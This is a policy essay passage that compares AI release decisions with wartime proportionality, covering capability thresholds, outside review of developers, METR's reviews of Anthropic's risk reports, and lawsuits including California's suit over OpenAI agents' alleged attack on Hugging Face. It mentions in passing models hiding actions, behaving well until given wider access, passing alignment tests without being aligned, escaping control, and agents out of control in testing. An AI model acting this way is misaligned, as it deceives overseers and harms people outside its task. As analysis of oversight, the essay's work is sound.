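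The cut-off value leads officers with different moral views to refer the same strikes to their superiors, provided they estimate the deaths in the same way. But it does not define proportionality, because killing eight civilians to destroy one lorry could be excessive, while killing twelve to destroy a missile base might not be.

Capability thresholds in AI companies' frameworks work similarly. When Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company required stronger safeguards. Crossing the threshold did not determine whether the benefits of a release would outweigh its harms.

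The main difference is that a casualty cut-off applies to the expected harm of a particular strike, whereas a capability threshold applies to what a model can do. A model that can break into well-defended networks is above the threshold whether fifty vetted maintainers use it or anyone can download its weights, although the expected harm is very different in the two cases. A limit on damage, such as the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues borrowed from California law, is closer to a casualty cut-off. It takes account of access, but estimating harm is much harder than testing a model's capabilities.

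People may also aim just below a fixed number. An officer who expects eleven deaths has a reason to look for an estimate of ten, and a developer whose model scores just above a threshold has a reason to prefer a test that gives a lower score. Worse, people may start to treat everything below the number as acceptable, so an officer who expects eight deaths may stop asking whether the target is worth them.

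Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees the casualty cut-off value as part of a wider trend towards turning legal and ethical judgments about targets into numbers. She worries that AI systems that analyse battlefield data and recommend actions will accelerate the trend, because they produce so many estimates so quickly that commanders may rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. She accepts that these systems can also help armies protect civilians.

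The phone-based estimates of how many people were in a building show why the worry is reasonable. An estimate of "five civilians" is really an average for the neighbourhood, but an officer may take it as a count for the building, compare it with a cut-off of ten, and feel no need to have anyone look. Similarly, a developer's estimate of 400 deaths from misuse could rest on an unstated guess about how many people want to make a weapon.

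Assessors can better address Dorsey's concern by keeping the numbers and recording where each estimate came from, how far it could be wrong, and what they think it leaves out. An executive who gives no numbers and says only that a model's risks are acceptable may have ignored the same gaps, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

### Whether AI is harder to judge than war

Armies can learn from centuries of wars, and lawyers can compare a new attack with earlier ones, but developers have only a few years of experience with dangerous models. This difference matters less than it may seem, because experts on war still disagree despite the long record. But past wars do provide evidence about how many people bombs kill and how enemies respond, and there is no comparable evidence about a pandemic started with an AI model's help.

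Harm from AI may also be worldwide and permanent. Survivors can learn from most military mistakes and change the rules, but nobody could do so after a mistake that killed everyone. Even a lesser disaster could be impossible to contain if thousands of people had already downloaded the model that caused it. Nuclear war is the closest military parallel, and people have judged it mainly by how much it could destroy, not by comparison with earlier nuclear wars.

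In other respects, developers have an easier task than commanders. They can usually spend weeks or months on an assessment, while an officer under fire may have minutes to decide. Competition can make that time feel short, but a rival's product launch is less urgent than an enemy attack. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop even after planning a release date.

Developers can also give the same model the same task a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, whereas an air force can't bomb the same neighbourhood twice to see whether a smaller bomb would have killed fewer people. Repeating tests this way makes parts of the estimate much more reliable. The tests cannot show how many people will attempt an attack, and developers need to rerun them as models and safeguards change.

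Staged access is probably the greatest advantage a developer has over a government considering war. Each stage can produce evidence for the next decision, as it did when Anthropic gradually widened access to Claude Mythos Preview. A government can rarely try a war on a small scale first, because the enemy will respond to the attack. Staging works best for harms that appear gradually, and it gives little warning of a catastrophe that needs only one malicious user or of a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

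### Whether other rules are more definite

The single sum at the end of a cost-benefit analysis depends on earlier choices, even though it makes the method look more precise than the proportionality test. The analyst has to choose a price for a life and decide whether to count people abroad and how to handle effects that have no price. The price of a life alone can reverse the result, as the worked assessment showed. Cost-benefit analysis avoids arguments about k only by setting it to one, which is itself a contested claim about how much good can justify a bystander's death.

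Official guidance can make such analyses more consistent. If a treasury tells every department to use the same price for a life, their results will be comparable even if philosophers dispute the price. A regulator could likewise set one value of k for all developers, so that each doesn't choose its own, though agreement on a value wouldn't show that it was correct.

Precaution is the idea that lack of proof should not prevent action against a possible serious harm. It does not require a precise probability, but one still has to decide how plausible and how serious a harm must be to justify action. The answer also depends on which danger one considers first. Releasing a model might help criminals attack hospitals, and withholding it might leave hospitals with security flaws that criminals already know about. A rule against every act that could cause serious harm would forbid both choices.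 Avoiding that result means comparing the dangers, which requires many of the same estimates as the proportionality test.

A fixed capability limit is more definite than the proportionality test on the day of the decision. The developer tests the model and does not release it if it scores too high. But the people who set the limit had to choose the capability test, the score and the amount of help testers would give the model. The limit also reflects an earlier judgment about how much danger the benefits could justify, even if nobody wrote it down.

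A limit has one advantage over a fresh assessment. People who set it before they know which model will reach it, or how much money that model could earn, are less able to adjust it to get the answer they want. This makes fixed limits attractive for capabilities that could kill millions, where the harm is so great that disputes about k or the value of convenience hardly matter. They are less suitable for an ability such as finding software flaws, because a limit that banned all access to a model with that ability would also stop software maintainers from using it.

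## Who makes the judgment and who checks it

A limit set in advance restrains a developer only if somebody else can check whether the developer has kept to it. The company that estimates the harm from a release also earns revenue from it, and most of the people the release endangers cannot question the estimate beforehand.

Many businesses judge their own risks, and most are careful because they would have to pay for any damage. This works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $5 billion from a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. These figures are invented, but Anthropic has warned investors of a similar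 gap. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

Companies do sometimes give up money for safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic by listing such decisions, including strict biology safeguards, the delay of Mythos and support for state regulation. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees that these were costly. But outsiders can't tell from past decisions whether the next one will go the same way, and Amodei himself wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size escaped harsh daily criticism.

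### Authority to impose a risk

Just war theory covers who may decide on a war as well as whether the decision is right. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a private person may not start a war, because he can take his grievance to a court. Aquinas thought that only a ruler may commit a community to war, because the ruler is responsible for the whole of it.

Some philosophers reject this condition. Cécile Fabre argues that people who face grave violations of their rights may fight back even if no state authorises them. Her argument is persuasive for the victims of a massacre, but it gives little support to an AI developer. Nobody is attacking the developer, and it endangers strangers partly for their benefit and partly for its own.

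Businesses' freedom to sell products without a public vote seems to depend on remedies for harm. For example, courts can make a careless baker compensate the customers he poisons, and officials can close his shop. This freedom is a weak basis for a developer to sell a product that could kill millions of people, because no court could put things right afterwards. The people in danger also cannot dismiss those who decide. Shareholders choose most companies' directors, and although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from its management, the public does not choose the trustees.

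A government licence would help, since voters can remove a government, but it would give people abroad no say, and governments tend to favour their own citizens. For the gravest risks, only an agreement among many states would come close to legitimate authority, and no such agreement exists. One could conclude that nobody may release a model that carries such a risk. A more modest conclusion, which also applies to lesser risks, is that decision-makers who lack authority over the people they endanger owe those people reasons that someone on their side can check.

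### Judging the procedure

Experts on proportionality disagree widely about how many deaths it permits. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, therefore proposes focusing on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian casualties afterwards. Even if investigators never agree on whether 20 deaths were too many, they can find out whether officers checked who was in the building, whether anyone considered a smaller bomb, and whether the army looked into the deaths.

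An army can follow every step of this approach and still make a terrible decision. It may also treat the steps as paperwork, especially if it investigates itself. A version for AI would therefore need a reviewer from outside the company and a written record that the reviewer can check.

| Entry in the record | What the developer states | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Which ones count, and who receives them | Whether one benefit appears twice |
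| Harms | Estimates for users, bystanders and people abroad, before any discount | Where each estimate came from |
| Baseline | What would happen without the release | Whether benefits and harms use the same baseline |
| Alternatives | Each restriction or delay considered, and why it was rejected | Which options are missing |
| Uncertainty | A range for each estimate, and the figure that would reverse the result | Whether the developer always chose the favourable end |

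A named executive should sign the record. In a committee, the engineers and lawyers may each assume that the other group examined the misuse estimate. A single executive who has to defend the whole assessment has a reason to find out whether anyone did. That executive's bonus should not depend on the launch date.

The reviewer needs the underlying evidence, including failed tests and reports from staff who disagreed, because a summary written by the company would let the company choose what the reviewer sees. The reviewer also needs the right to publish a disagreement, and enough time before the release for that disagreement to affect the decision.

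Finally, the developer should record what would make it withdraw the model. In the worked assessment, the developer expected misuse of the restricted release to cause 30 deaths a year, and the release would stop being proportionate at about 147 if only protective benefits counted. The developer could promise to suspend access if new evidence raised its estimate above 100 deaths a year. It should not wait for 100 people to die, so the trigger has to be something it can observe earlier, such as a partner leaking its access or a new jailbreak defeating the safeguards. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the case for publishing them cannot rely on withdrawal.

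The investigation after a release would compare the developer's estimates with what happened. If a developer had underestimated misuse by half in three releases, a reviewer could ask it to double its next estimate. Corrections for optimism would gradually come to rest on the developer's record instead of guesswork. But reviewers would learn very little about tiny chances of catastrophe this way, because they should expect ten safe releases in a row whether the chance of disaster per release is one in a thousand or one in a million.

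### Testing duties for AI weapons

The closest existing model for the first half of this procedure is for weapons. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue that the ethics of war also covers how states prepare for it. They say that before a state deploys a weapon that uses AI to find or choose targets, it must test the weapon's safety and reliability and review whether the weapon can comply with international law.

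Regan and Davidovic give two reasons for special care. AI systems are often brittle, meaning they fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators may not notice. Many are also opaque, so an officer can't tell why the system recommended a target. Because nobody can test such a weapon in every situation it might encounter, Regan and Davidovic want testing to continue throughout its life, with some tests repeated whenever it enters a new environment. They favour deploying it gradually, as hospitals give junior doctors more independence over time. They also want testers to compare it with a human or another alternative doing the same task.

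Most of this applies readily to a release. An agent that passed its tests for drafting a hospital's letters needs new tests before it can change patients' records. The comparison with other methods is also useful because it is a form of the necessity test. If ordinary scanning software would find most of the flaws in a hospital's systems, the developer can't count finding all of them as a benefit of its model.

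Their second duty is to avoid alarming rivals. When one state seems to be gaining a decisive advantage, others may rush out weapons they have barely tested. States should therefore avoid talk of an arms race, commit publicly to testing, and share information about how they test. An AI company can alarm its rivals in the same way. Mowshowitz lists, among other criticisms, Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A rival that believes this has a reason to cut its own testing short.

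A state normally gives its weapons to its own trained soldiers, whereas a developer gives its model to strangers. Developers therefore have to test what malicious users can do with the model as well as how it behaves when used properly. Regan and Davidovic leave most of the checking to the state that wants the weapon. They point to the practice of the United States, which discloses how it reviews weapons but not its review of any particular weapon. Rival armies may not accept more openness than that, but people endangered by a model's release need someone to examine the actual evidence.

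### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to do something like this. In October 2026 it published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewed section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

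The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

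A reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities does not carry over to a more capable model. A release record should therefore state the reason for each estimate, so that readers can tell when the estimate no longer holds. If Anthropic's next model were much better at hiding its actions, the October verdict would barely apply to it, even if every safeguard stayed the same.

The review also shows why access matters. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples omitted from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they saw only that document, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. Even an unused veto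 weakens the system, because the public cannot know whether a company has blocked other reviews.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more freedom. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, evaluators with much fuller access again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

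Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, which is considerably better than silence. A second reviewer with access to the same unredacted evidence, perhaps from a government, would be a further improvement.

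These reviews dealt with risk. A reviewer of a release record would also have to examine the benefits and the alternatives, and a company has as much reason to overstate the benefits as to understate the danger.

### What the law asks

Governments apply several standards to releases, and most are less demanding than proportionality. A disclosure law makes a company describe a danger but lets it release the model anyway. A ban on unreasonable risk goes further. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American negligence case, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. By that test, a company is negligent if it leaves out a $20 million safeguard that would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of $5 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $50 million. The test resembles necessity more than proportionality because it compares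 a release with a safer version of the same release. A company that had taken every worthwhile precaution could pass even if the remaining danger outweighed the benefits.

| Rule or case | Can it stop a release? | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious risk, with a proportionality test that protects the company |
| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosure, and keeping one's published rules |
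| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Disclosure |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Possibly, by court order | Unreasonable harm, and deception |
| Nonprofits' suit against five developers | Yes, if they win | Unlawful business practices |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can demand further safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk. The Act does not require providers to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms by some margin. The EU's own proportionality principle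 does not require them to justify a release either. It protects providers by requiring the Commission to justify a restriction.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. If a developer wrote its required margin k into that framework, that commitment would have some legal force. This gives developers an incentive to promise little. Mowshowitz reports the criticism that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

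New York came closer to a substantive limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to SB 53.

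The courts may supply the missing standard. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged practices.

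Part of the state's case is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. California courts decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable mainly by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social usefulness of the conduct. This standard is the closest here to proportionality, although it doesn't require the usefulness to exceed the harm several times over. The state accepts in its complaint that AI could advance science and guard against cyberattacks, so a court would have benefits to weigh against the harm. The state also alleges deception, which doesn't depend on that comparison because misleading people about safeguards is wrong even if the models are worth the risk.

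OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a poor defence of the conduct, because an unreasonable risk is still unreasonable when the whole industry takes it.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on a California law against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A practice is usually unlawful under this law because it breaks some other law, so a court could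 rule for the nonprofits without weighing benefits.

Their evidence includes warnings from AI executives, such as the estimate by Amodei, a defendant, of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". His figure covers AI as a whole, but a proportionality test would require an estimate of how much of the danger comes from the particular models a judge is asked to stop.

Another lawsuit creates the opposite pressure. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Five developers who could prevent a disaster only by holding back together would face the same accusation. A government can remove that obstacle by ordering or authorising the delay.

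The American federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI executives signed an accord at the White House that includes independent audits, and President Donald Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Until it does, a company can still release a model that fails an audit.

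### The case against outside control

Outside review takes time, and people can die because of the delay. The restricted release in the worked assessment would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 50, so delaying it by a month would lead to about 42 deaths that the release would have prevented and avoid about four that it would have caused. If the review had a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would kill 1,000 people, it would save 100 lives on average, far more than the delay would lose. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would save only ten, and the delay would do more harm than the review prevented. The harm from delay is a good reason to exempt minor releases and to let reviewers work alongside the company's own testers from the start, but a weak reason to skip review of models that might cause a catastrophe.

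The second objection is that officials know less about a model than the people who built it. They may block a safe release because they misunderstand a test, or approve a dangerous one because the company's experts sound confident. Hiring specialist evaluators would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to certify a company against. The company lacks these methods too, so its greater knowledge of the model does not justify trusting its conclusion. Cotra wants the evidence made transparent so that more people can help develop the standards.

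National interest is the objection with the most influence in Washington. Swenson describes Trump as a supporter of rapid development to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China. A slow regulator could make the country lose its lead, and an evaluator with access to everything could leak secrets to a rival. Security vetting can reduce the risk of leaks. The risk of losing the lead is a reason for speed only if the loss would expose people to some serious wrong, and that argument belongs in the release record. A government that wants its companies to win is also an interested party, so its approval cannot replace an independent review.

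Officials might also use a veto for purposes unrelated to safety, such as punishing a company that had criticised them. Courts can guard against this by requiring the government to give reasons, but the law must also settle how strong those reasons have to be. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Such a bar would protect developers from arbitrary officials by making the government prove the danger, but under proportionality, whoever endangers bystanders must justify doing so.

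These objections are stronger against a veto over every release than against a right to inspect the evidence. An evaluator who can publish findings but can't block a release causes little delay and has little power to abuse. A veto is easier to defend for models that could kill very large numbers of people, because a critical report published after such a disaster would come too late to help the victims.
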